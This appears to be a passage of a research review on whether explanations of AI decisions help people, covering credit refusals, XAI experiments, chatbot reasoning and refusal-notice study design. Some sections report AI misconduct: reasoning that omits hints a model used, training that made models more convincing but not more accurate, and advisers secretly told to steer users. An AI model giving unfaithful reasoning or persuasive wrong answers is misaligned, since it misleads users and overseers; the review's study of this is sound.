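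The two-feature version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see this calculation were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

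Participants also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and predicted a price that was far too high. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, although they had all the information they needed to find it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, and got the same result. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This time, seeing the calculation did no detectable harm, perhaps because people had already looked carefully at each apartment.

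In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's calculation may also have corrected its prediction less because their own guess of that prediction was in front of them when they gave their final estimate. People who understood the model guessed a high price for the unusual apartment, and may have stayed close to it. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore left out the guess. People who saw the calculation again corrected less, so the guess can't have been the whole cause. When participants were warned that the apartment was unusual, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

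This suggests the calculation drew attention away from the apartment. The rule in the FCA experiment may also have drawn attention away from the applicant. A lender could ask staff to make their own assessment first, as in the third experiment. Warnings are harder to adopt, because someone has to know which cases are unusual, and a mistyped balance may look ordinary.

### Ratings that failed to predict performance

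*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's ratings of explanations with their performance. Participants looked at photos of 24 meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. It explained this advice either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals.

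Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients to the one that showed similar meals, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredients and 63% of the time with the similar meals. Choosing the explanation that most users preferred would therefore have let more of the AI's mistakes through.

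Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two explanations, because people did about equally well with either one when the AI was right. The choice of explanation would matter more if the AI made mistakes more often, or if its mistakes were more serious than misjudging the fat in a meal.

Another 183 people were shown the true fat content and asked to predict the AI's decision. In this task, 62% preferred the similar meals, and people predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. A researcher using only this test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which explanation people prefer when making their own decisions, and would have missed the difference in how well they catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues think that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. This account fits the study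 of university dropouts, where a large share of people hardly looked at the explanations.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, all of the evidence concerns meals and two styles of explanation, so it shows that ratings can mislead but not how often.

### The illusion of understanding

The zipper and can-opener experiments described earlier found a kind of overconfidence that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Knowing what a zipper does and being able to see its parts can feel like knowing how it works. People rarely have to give a full explanation, so they seldom discover what they don't know.

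An explanation of an AI decision can make people feel that they understand the decision better than they do. An applicant who reads that her bank balance counted most may feel that she understands why she was refused. If the bank asked her whether another $5,000 in the account would change the result, she might realise that she does not know.

The illusion seems to be stronger for human decision-makers. In 2021, Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge reported that people thought they understood a doctor's diagnosis of skin cancer better than an algorithm's. When participants had to explain how each reached a diagnosis, their confidence in their understanding fell more for the doctor. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argued in 2022 that people project their own way of thinking onto other humans more than onto algorithms. Some respondents in the UK poll who wanted humans to make and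 explain decisions may therefore have overestimated how well they would understand a human's reasons.

Feeling that they understand a system can also lead people to rely on it too little. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024), participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided how many loaves to order. An AI recommended a quantity, and only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than they would have by always following its advice. Participants given no details of the AI's method took its advice 45% of the time, compared with 36% for those who learned both its purpose and how it calculated each order, step by step.

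The researchers call this "computational overconfidence" because people who saw the calculation seemed to think they could do better themselves. This is the researchers' interpretation, and some people may just have disliked the method. Either way, seeing how the AI worked made people follow good advice less, whereas in the apartment experiments it made them correct bad predictions less. Neither change in trust matched the quality of the AI's output.

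How well people score on a test of their understanding seems to be a better guide to how well they decide than how well they feel they understand. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who did better on questions about which features mattered also made better decisions with the AI's help. People who found the explanations useful and trusted the AI were more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. These are correlations, so people who did well on the questions may just have been more careful.

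### Explanations with no content

If a feeling of understanding is enough to satisfy people, an explanation might not need any content. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when the person gave a real reason. But when the person had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

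Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in 2019 with an app that recommended meals. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, but the study's 30 participants were too few to rule out a sizeable difference. In the lemonade-stand experiment described earlier, people similarly offered more for advice after reading a general statement about the data behind it.

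A misleading explanation may do more harm than an empty one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much when they were given a misleading explanation as when they were given one that revealed the bias. This is a particular concern with language models because they can write a fluent reason for almost anything.

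The photocopier result suggests that people accept empty reasons mainly when little is at stake. Someone refused a mortgage would probably read an explanation more critically than someone choosing lunch. But participants in the FCA experiment were looking for mistakes and could earn money by finding them, and they still became more confident while their judgement got worse.

### When explanations help

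Other experiments have found benefits. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people classify reports as normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction and some saw a prediction with an explanation. The explanations improved their performance. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) also found a benefit from highlighting the areas of an image that led to an AI's prediction, but their participants were experts doing inspection work.

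Some explanations may help people judge a decision because they are easy to check. An inspector who sees a highlighted area can look there for a defect, which is quicker than searching the whole image. But an applicant who is told that debt collections were the "most important" item can't tell from that whether they should have been. The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* describes research that treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and finds that explanations can reduce over-reliance in some situations.

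But images don't always help. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified species. Seeing the AI's prediction made them more accurate, but adding an explanation didn't improve their accuracy significantly further. People who saw explanations also copied the AI's answers more often, including the wrong ones.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 such studies. People given an AI's advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people given the advice alone. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. If the standard deviation were 15 percentage points of accuracy, the gains would be about 8 points and 1.4 points.

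Even the small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example because researchers had excluded some participants. In studies with a low risk, it was only 0.05, which was not statistically different from zero.

Average accuracy can also hide the problem that matters most to an affected person. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and people follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They will be right in

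0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases

Now suppose an explanation persuades them to follow it 80% of the time. They will be right in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases

With the explanation, people's accuracy has risen by 6 points, but they catch only 20% of the AI's mistakes instead of 30%. A bank might be pleased with the explanation, but an applicant the AI wrongly refused would be worse off, because people would be less likely to catch the mistake.

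Haag also found no significant difference between feature-based, counterfactual and example-based explanations. The choice may still matter in a particular case. In the FCA experiment, the gap between the data list and the combination with a rule was about 0.4 standard deviations. An explanation that helps with one kind of mistake and hurts with another could easily have an average effect near zero.

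Most of these experiments may also have been too short for people to learn much. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI. People typically completed 30 tasks in one session without being told whether their answers were right. Only ten studies had any conditions with such feedback. A loan officer who learns over several years which borrowers repay might get more out of explanations, but a refused applicant usually has one letter and no chance to practise.

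### Reasons as fair treatment

Explanations may be worth giving even if they don't improve anyone's judgement. On one view, a bank that refuses an applicant owes her its reasons because she is a person who can understand and dispute them, and refusing her without reasons treats her as a file to process. A country's highest court acts on a similar idea when it gives the losing side a written judgment, even though that side cannot appeal.

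Other arguments rest on what people can do with reasons. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to know how institutions make decisions in order to plan their lives and stand up for their interests. Despite their results, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that policymakers may demand transparent models in court to be sure race plays no part in the decisions. An expert could check this for thousands of defendants, even if most of them could not do so themselves.

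Researchers have tested whether explanations make decisions seem fairer, with mixed results. According to Belton and colleagues, Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation affected people's sense of justice less than the kind of decision did, while Dodge and colleagues found in a small experiment that the type of explanation did affect it. Surveys can't settle, however, whether a bank owes people reasons. An empty explanation might make a refusal feel fairer, but a bank that knowingly sent one would be treating its customers with contempt.

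The argument from respect therefore supports only true explanations that people can follow. It can also conflict with the aim of helping people catch mistakes. In the FCA experiment, the exact rule was the most candid account of the decision, and people who read it did worst. A bank might be able to serve both aims by sending the reasons with all the information it holds about the applicant and marking what the algorithm ignored. None of the four letters did this.

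## What do people want from the reasons and reasoning that chatbots give?

The letters in the FCA experiment were fixed, so a customer who didn't understand one could not ask for it to be reworded. A chatbot can reword its reasons and answer follow-up questions for as long as the customer likes. Chatbots run on large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In experiments, many people favoured model-written reasoning that looked well organised, and longer explanations made people more confident. Model-written reasons sometimes help people judge an answer, mainly when people can check the reasons against something in front of them.

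### What is different about a chatbot's reasons?

Suppose the bank uses its points model to refuse the applicant, and a language model only puts the result into plain English. The text should match the calculation, 5 + 2 = 7, and anyone with the scoring rule can check that it does. If the bank instead gives the whole application to the language model and lets it decide, the model writes a new text when the applicant asks why she was refused. That text fits her application and the refusal, but it might name her low savings even if her age made the difference. Neither she nor the bank can easily check it against the calculation that led to the refusal, which involved billions of numbers.

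*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that the reasons chatbots give for their output are not really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced it. *The Explainability Trap* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, goes further and treats the answer and the explanation as two independent computations. They are not fully independent when both belong to one conversation, because the model reuses some of its earlier internal calculations, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes those calculations correctly.

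Many chatbots also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and display it or a summary of it. This reasoning can influence the answer, but it can also look complete while omitting the deciding factor. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put hints in test questions and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, according to tianpan.co. Anthropic has since released newer models, and real questions rarely contain planted hints, so the figure doesn't show how often a current chatbot's reasoning misleads people.

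The written steps may also matter less than they seem to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined which steps in a model's reasoning, mostly on mathematical problems, changed its chances of reaching the right answer. When a model without extended reasoning got a problem wrong, the step that most often mattered was the one stating the final answer. The researchers suggest that such a model often makes up the wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. Someone who checked the earlier steps might therefore find no mistakes.

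### Do people read the reasoning?

Chatbots often put their reasoning behind a line that users can click to expand. Researchers seem to have published little or nothing on how often people click it. The news readers described earlier rarely looked at reasons hidden behind an icon, but someone who has just asked a chatbot a question may be more curious.

People may value a chatbot's reasoning without reading it. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people found a system transparent and trusted it if they knew it offered explanations, even when they didn't read them. A company could gain trust by adding a reasoning panel that hardly anyone reads. Users may be assuming that somebody else checks the reasoning, which would be a mistake if nobody does.

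Raw reasoning can also be unpleasant to read. Bhambri and colleagues, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), trained four language models on several kinds of reasoning text. The models were most accurate when trained on text from R1, a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. But people rated R1's text the hardest to interpret and the most tiring to read.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use such reasoning to improve models and should write separate explanations for users. Separate explanations would suit readers, but they are further removed from the process that produced the answer and could easily leave out a strange or contradictory step that would have warned the reader.

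### What kind of reasoning do people prefer?

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through university classes and gave them problems that involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several texts. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, and the researchers kept only problems it solved correctly in every format. They then inserted a single mistake into some of the reasoning texts and asked participants to find any errors. At the end, participants chose the format they liked best.

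| Format | Liked best | Saw a mistake in a correct text | Located the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| The problem split into smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A template from earlier problems, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

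People located the mistake most often in plain steps, and far more often than in the format that began with a plan, perhaps because a sensible plan made the steps below it look sensible too. The format with a plan was the most popular, but only narrowly, as 13 people liked it best and 11 preferred the plain steps.

The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence. Each participant checked each format only once, so 19.2% must be 5 of 26 answers, and 7.7% is probably 2 of 26. If a few participants had answered differently, the order could have reversed. The gap in locating mistakes is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

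### How do length and tone affect confidence?

Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), varied the length of the explanations that accompanied answers from models such as GPT-3.5. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling which were right. As a hypothetical example, if confidence rises from 70% to 80% for right answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones, the gap between them stays at 10 points.

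Tone also had a strong effect on people's confidence. They were least confident when the explanation included "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it sounded certain, so they understood these phrases much as intended. A chatbot could use such phrases to help people decide when to trust it, but only if the phrases match how likely its answers are to be right.

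The models in these experiments are now very old, but the results are mainly about readers, who have changed less. The experiments measured confidence, so they don't show that people like long explanations, and the Facebook users described earlier wanted short ones.

### When do chatbots' reasons help?

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which explanations did not help with one task but helped a lot with another. In the first task, 27 people solved abstract visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

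Another 100 people, split into five groups, did similar puzzles. Those who read an explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw only its estimated chance of being right corrected 37.5%. Each group had only about 20 people, and the differences between the groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The researchers originally called the paper "The Persuasion Paradox" but gave it a more cautious title in August 2026.

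The second task used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI that was right 60% of the time. The 80 participants did best with explanations written by a language model.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| The AI's stated probability of being right | 47.0% |

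Based on the figures, people who saw the model's explanation were right about 89% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 55% for people who saw a probability. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 47.5% with an explanation and 35.0% with a probability. Explanations therefore helped more than probabilities mainly because people accepted more of the AI's correct answers, but the explanations did not make people worse at rejecting wrong ones.

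The difference between the tasks may be due to how easily people could check the explanation, as with the highlighted images described earlier. A reader can compare a claim about an argument with the passage itself, but to check a description of a visual pattern, she has to turn it back into shapes. This fits five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, which SmarterArticles also describes. Their 731 participants navigated mazes with an AI's help, and whether they relied on it too much depended partly on how hard the explanation was to use. But Cohen and colleagues changed the model and the style of explanation as well as the task, so their experiments can't prove that ease of checking was the cause.

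If a chatbot told the refused applicant that her balance was $4,000, she could check this in a few seconds, but she would have nothing to check if it said that her "overall financial profile" suggested a high risk.

Sources can make it easier to check a chatbot's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The researchers therefore recommend providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies. A company that edits its chatbot's explanations only to make them more coherent might remove contradictions that could help people notice wrong answers.

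The average benefit of written explanations may be small. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave one for each kind of data. The overall effect was barely statistically significant. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

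How people respond to an explanation also depends on what they already know. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research in which non-experts deferred to a medical AI most when a language model explained its output, and became more confident in their wrong answers. Clinicians were better at resisting incorrect explanations, apparently because they already had a diagnosis in mind. An applicant refused credit knows her own finances well but little about credit scoring, so she may be able to resist a false claim about her balance but not one about how lenders assess risk.

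Expertise protects people less when no answer is clearly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced data analysts work with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People can therefore adopt a model's reasons as their own, which makes it harder to find out afterwards what persuaded them.

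A doubtful user can ask a chatbot for evidence, but the reply may not show whether the answer is right. The Harvard D^3 Institute describes research on professionals who tried to verify a model's output, in which the model could respond with more arguments for its original answer. A follow-up question helps most if it asks for something the user can check elsewhere.

### The experiment with 228 evaluators

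In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested model-written reasons in a real competition. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had received 531 proposals for making healthcare fairer. The researchers picked 48 at random and had 228 people decide which deserved a full review. Of these people, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with the programme and 156 were students or recent graduates, although press reports call the whole group experienced evaluators.

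The evaluators used five criteria. Three were mostly factual, such as whether the project had reached the prototype stage. The other two depended on judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Each evaluator judged proposals under two of three conditions, in a random order: alone, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, or with both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

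The table shows how often evaluators made the decision that the AI recommended, or would have recommended when they worked alone.

| AI's recommendation | Alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The AI's reasons made people more likely to follow it only when it rejected a proposal on a matter of judgement, such as whether the proposal was good enough, rather than on something an evaluator could check in the application, such as whether there was a prototype. The AI's overall effect was similar for students and for people connected with the programme.

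Following the AI more did not lead to better choices. In the 2025 paper, evaluators who saw only the recommendation selected proposals that outside judges rated more highly than those selected by the other two groups. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes a newer version that compares the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. In that version, recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed this gain. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, also reports that the reasons substantially increased rejections of proposals that the experts would have advanced.

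The team's conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), differs on one point, stating that evaluators who were given reasons also did better than those working alone. It is therefore more certain that the reasons added nothing to the gain than that they removed all of it.

If the reasons mainly added rejections without improving accuracy, at least about half of those extra rejections must have been wrong, since each one either corrected an error or created one. The researchers had also set the AI to be strict, because the programme needed to screen out more than half of its entries. The AI recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 proposals, so greater trust in it mostly meant more rejections. Reasons from a more lenient AI might have led people to accept too many proposals instead.

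Evaluators also had only 2.5 minutes per proposal, while the AI wrote about 1,000 words of reasons, or 200 for each criterion. Reading these at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, not counting the proposal itself. People with more time might check the reasons more carefully. When the AI rejected a proposal on factual grounds and gave reasons, evaluators were more likely to overrule it the more they clicked around the application. But they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

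### Can human ratings teach chatbots to persuade?

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters typically compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. Software uses these choices to build a reward score, often with the same logit formula that researchers use in choice experiments. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The score reflects accuracy only as far as raters can recognise it.

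Suppose raters take off 2 points when they notice a mistake and add 0.5 for a convincing explanation. If they notice one mistake in five, a mistake lowers the score by 0.4 points on average, so a wrong answer with a convincing explanation scores higher than a right answer with a clumsy one. If they notice half of the mistakes, a mistake lowers the score by 1 point on average, and the right answer scores higher. A right answer with a convincing explanation scores best in both cases, so the danger of training a chatbot to give convincing wrong answers is greatest where its style is easier to improve than its accuracy.

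In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human feedback about difficult reading questions and programming tasks. The models became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but the answers were no more accurate. People with limited time accepted more wrong answers as a result.

Ratings can also miss advice that harms the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases or personal problems. Two of the three advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, and one of these also used known influence tactics. These two made the odds of preferring that option roughly 5 to 8 times higher.

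For purchases, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. With enough ratings, a company could detect that difference, and training would favour the neutral adviser. But for personal problems, 86.5% called one of the misleading advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one, so ratings would hardly have distinguished them. The researchers had told these advisers to mislead people, so the experiment shows that bad advice can go undetected in ratings, but it doesn't show that training on ratings produces bad advice.

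Several things limit the problem. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, where a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. They can hire expert raters and give them enough time and sources to notice more mistakes. Convincing explanations are also not always harmful. In the LSAT experiment, the model's explanations helped people more than the experts' did, so rewarding explanations like these could have improved people's decisions.

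These safeguards work less well for a bank's chatbot. No computer can check whether an explanation helped a refused applicant understand her position, and she may never learn whether the refusal was justified. If the bank trained the chatbot on customers' ratings, a reassuring explanation of a mistaken refusal could score higher than a blunt one that helped her find the mistyped balance.

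## How should explanation tools be designed and tested?

A refusal notice should make it easy for the applicant to take any steps she needs to take next, such as correcting a mistyped balance. A lender has to test a notice to find out whether it does. The experiments described so far give reasonable guidance on several design choices, but hardly any involved people a real lender had refused, so each choice is still partly a guess.

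### Design choices for a refusal notice

When a lender refuses an application, it should show the main explanation without requiring a click. Students who saw the tutoring system's explanations automatically learned more than those who had to open them, and only one Blendle user in ten saw any of the reasons behind the icon. Refused applicants have more reason to look than news readers, so showing them the explanation automatically may help them less. For frequent, minor decisions such as which advertisement to display, a link is probably enough, since people wanted an explanation for only 30% of the advertisements they saw.

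The notice should start with a short page that links to more detail. Facebook users asked for brief explanations, and none of the tutoring students opened the page that took the most clicks to reach. The first page should therefore include everything an applicant needs to spot a mistake. The exact scoring rule can go behind the link, because adding it made people in the FCA experiment worse at challenging flawed decisions. We can only guess how much a first page can hold before refused applicants stop reading.

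For the applicant whose $14,000 balance someone had typed as $4,000, a notice built around contesting mistakes could include this checklist.

| What we have on file | Did it count? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Account balance: $4,000 | Yes, this was the main reason | Correct this |
| Yearly income: $50,000 | Yes, but much less | Correct this |
| Age: 32 | No | Correct this |

The checklist combines the strengths of the FCA's data list and its feature-based explanation, so it might help people notice both ignored details and wrong data. This is a guess, and people might also miss the wrong number on a longer page.

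The notice could also include the question, "Do you know anything about these details that we don't?" In Chan's second experiment, people valued an explanation more after brief guidance on how to combine it with what they already knew. A single question might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

Loan officers should record their own assessment before they see the AI's score, which may have prevented harm in the apartment experiments. If race or gender counted against an applicant in the model's score, the tool should automatically show this to the officer, because Chan's participants were more likely to avoid such information when they had money at stake. The tool should also show it to someone with the power to withdraw the model, because in another experiment explanations that mentioned gender made decisions less equal. None of these experiments took place in a bank, and loan officers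 there may behave differently from the participants.

Auditors, such as regulators or a bank's internal reviewers, need the model itself, its exact rules and the records of thousands of decisions and repayments. They look for patterns that can't be seen in any single letter, such as a higher rate of wrong refusals in one group. This recommendation is based on reasoning, since none of the experiments tested auditors.

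### A study of one refusal notice

A lender can't plant mistakes in real refusals, because the mistakes would harm applicants. It could instead run a study with a small real prize.

The lender recruits 4,200 adults who have recently applied for credit and invites them to apply for a $20 award. They enter six details about their own finances, such as income, savings and missed payments. The rules state that all six details count and that anyone with enough points gets the award. The lender sets the passing score so that about half qualify.

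Before announcing any decisions, the lender asks a random half of the participants which kind of notice they would want after a refusal, describing each kind in a sentence. It asks only half because the question might make people more likely to read the notice, and comparing the two halves would show whether it does.

The lender then refuses everyone. This is correct for people who don't qualify. For those who do, the refusal is based on one of two planted mistakes, chosen at random: the system has either used a wrong value for one detail or ignored a detail that should have counted. Because the rules are public, nobody can dispute what counts as a mistake, unlike in the FCA experiment. The lender doesn't warn participants about mistakes, since real applicants get no warning. An ethics committee would have to approve this deception, and the lender would have to reveal it afterwards.

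The lender assigns participants to five groups at random.

| Group | People | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasons | 950 | The names of the two details that counted most |
| Counterfactual | 950 | The short reasons and one change that would have led to approval |
| Checklist | 950 | The short reasons and the checklist |
| Checklist on request | 950 | The short reasons and a link that opens the checklist |
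| Checklist after a wait | 400 | The same link, with a 30-second wait that the notice mentions in advance |

The lender logs who opens the checklist and how long they keep it open. The wait tests whether people will give up time to see the checklist, and it avoids the confusion people show when they bid money under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. If 50% open the checklist without a wait and 40% open it with a 30-second wait, about a fifth of those who would have opened it don't think it is worth the wait. For someone who values her time at $15 an hour, 30 seconds is worth about 12 cents.

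When participants close the notice, they rate how satisfying it was and how well they understood the decision. They then have two weeks to appeal. Every notice links to the same five-minute form, which asks what was wrong, and people whose appeals succeed get the $20. After two weeks, the lender asks those who didn't appeal whether they had noticed a mistake and, if so, why they didn't contest it. It then pays everyone it wrongly refused.

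The main result is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and name the actual mistake. Suppose this share is 30% with the counterfactual and 40% with the checklist. A gap of 10 points is plausible, since the equivalent gaps between the data list and the feature-based explanation in the FCA experiment were about 12 and 15 points. The number of wrongly refused people needed in each group is

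n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, a depends on how strictly the lender guards against false alarms, and b on how sure it wants to be of detecting a real difference. The lender plans to compare the checklist with each of the other three large groups, so it divides the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by three, which gives a = 2.39. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, b = 0.84. Then

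n = (2.39 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.1² ≈ 470

About half of each group is wrongly refused, so each group needs about 940 people, or 950 with a small margin. Detecting a 5-point gap would take nearly four times as many. For either kind of mistake on its own, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more.

### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The lender should write down what it will do in each case before it collects any data. Otherwise, it could pick whichever measure favours the notice it already likes.

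| Result | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| The checklist produces more justified appeals than the short reasons and the counterfactual, with few extra unjustified ones | Adopt the checklist |
| The checklist produces about as many justified appeals on request as when everyone sees it | Put it behind a link and keep the notice short |
| Everyone benefits from seeing the checklist, but few people open it on request | Show it automatically |
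| Justified and unjustified appeals rise by similar amounts | Reject the notice, since it encourages complaints without improving judgement |
| People notice mistakes but don't appeal | Make appealing easier |
| People like the counterfactual best but make fewer justified appeals with it than with the short reasons | Don't use it as the main notice |
| No notice does clearly better | Choose the simplest accurate notice, or run a larger study |

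To judge the checklist on request, the lender should compare everyone who was offered it, whether or not they opened it, with the other groups. Comparing people who opened the checklist with people who didn't would be misleading, because careful people are probably more likely both to open it and to spot a mistake.

People could easily like a counterfactual explanation that harms their judgement. If the notice tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a balance of $14,000, she will realise that the lender has the wrong figure. But if it tells her she would have needed an income of $100,000, she may think about her salary and never check the balance.

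Popularity still has some value, since people may not read a notice they dislike, so the lender could test a version that offers the counterfactual only after the applicant has confirmed her details. But it should not keep a popular notice just because the harm was not statistically significant. Even if the counterfactual and the short reasons produced the same share of justified appeals in the test, the true difference could plausibly be as much as 6 points either way.

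The lender also needs to know how often its real refusals are wrong, which it can estimate by having staff recheck a random sample of files. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people a year, and the checklist raises the appeal rate from 30% to 40% among people wrongly refused and from 10% to 12% among those rightly refused. Each corrected mistake is worth $500, and each unjustified appeal costs the applicant and the lender $40 in total.

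| Share of refusals that are wrong | Extra justified appeals | Extra unjustified appeals | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 190 | $25,000 | $7,600 |
| 1% | 10 | 198 | $5,000 | $7,920 |

The checklist is clearly worthwhile if 5% of refusals are wrong, but not if only 1% are. The study is too small to measure a two-point rise in unjustified appeals. The lender should therefore send the new notice to a random half of its real refused applicants, without planted mistakes, and track appeals. This would also show whether people who are refused a real loan behave like people who lose $20.

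### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court clarified this entitlement on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good.

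The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and suggested that a counterfactual could be appropriate. An organisation that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

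The FCA experiment supports the court's doubts about algorithms, because people who read the exact rule did worst. But the ruling concerns the data the organisation used, and people in the experiment also benefited from seeing data the algorithm had ignored. An applicant could get those data by requesting a copy of her file, though she would have to work out for herself which data had been left out of the decision.

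Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by such a decision can obtain a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It is therefore most useful where a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR right covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

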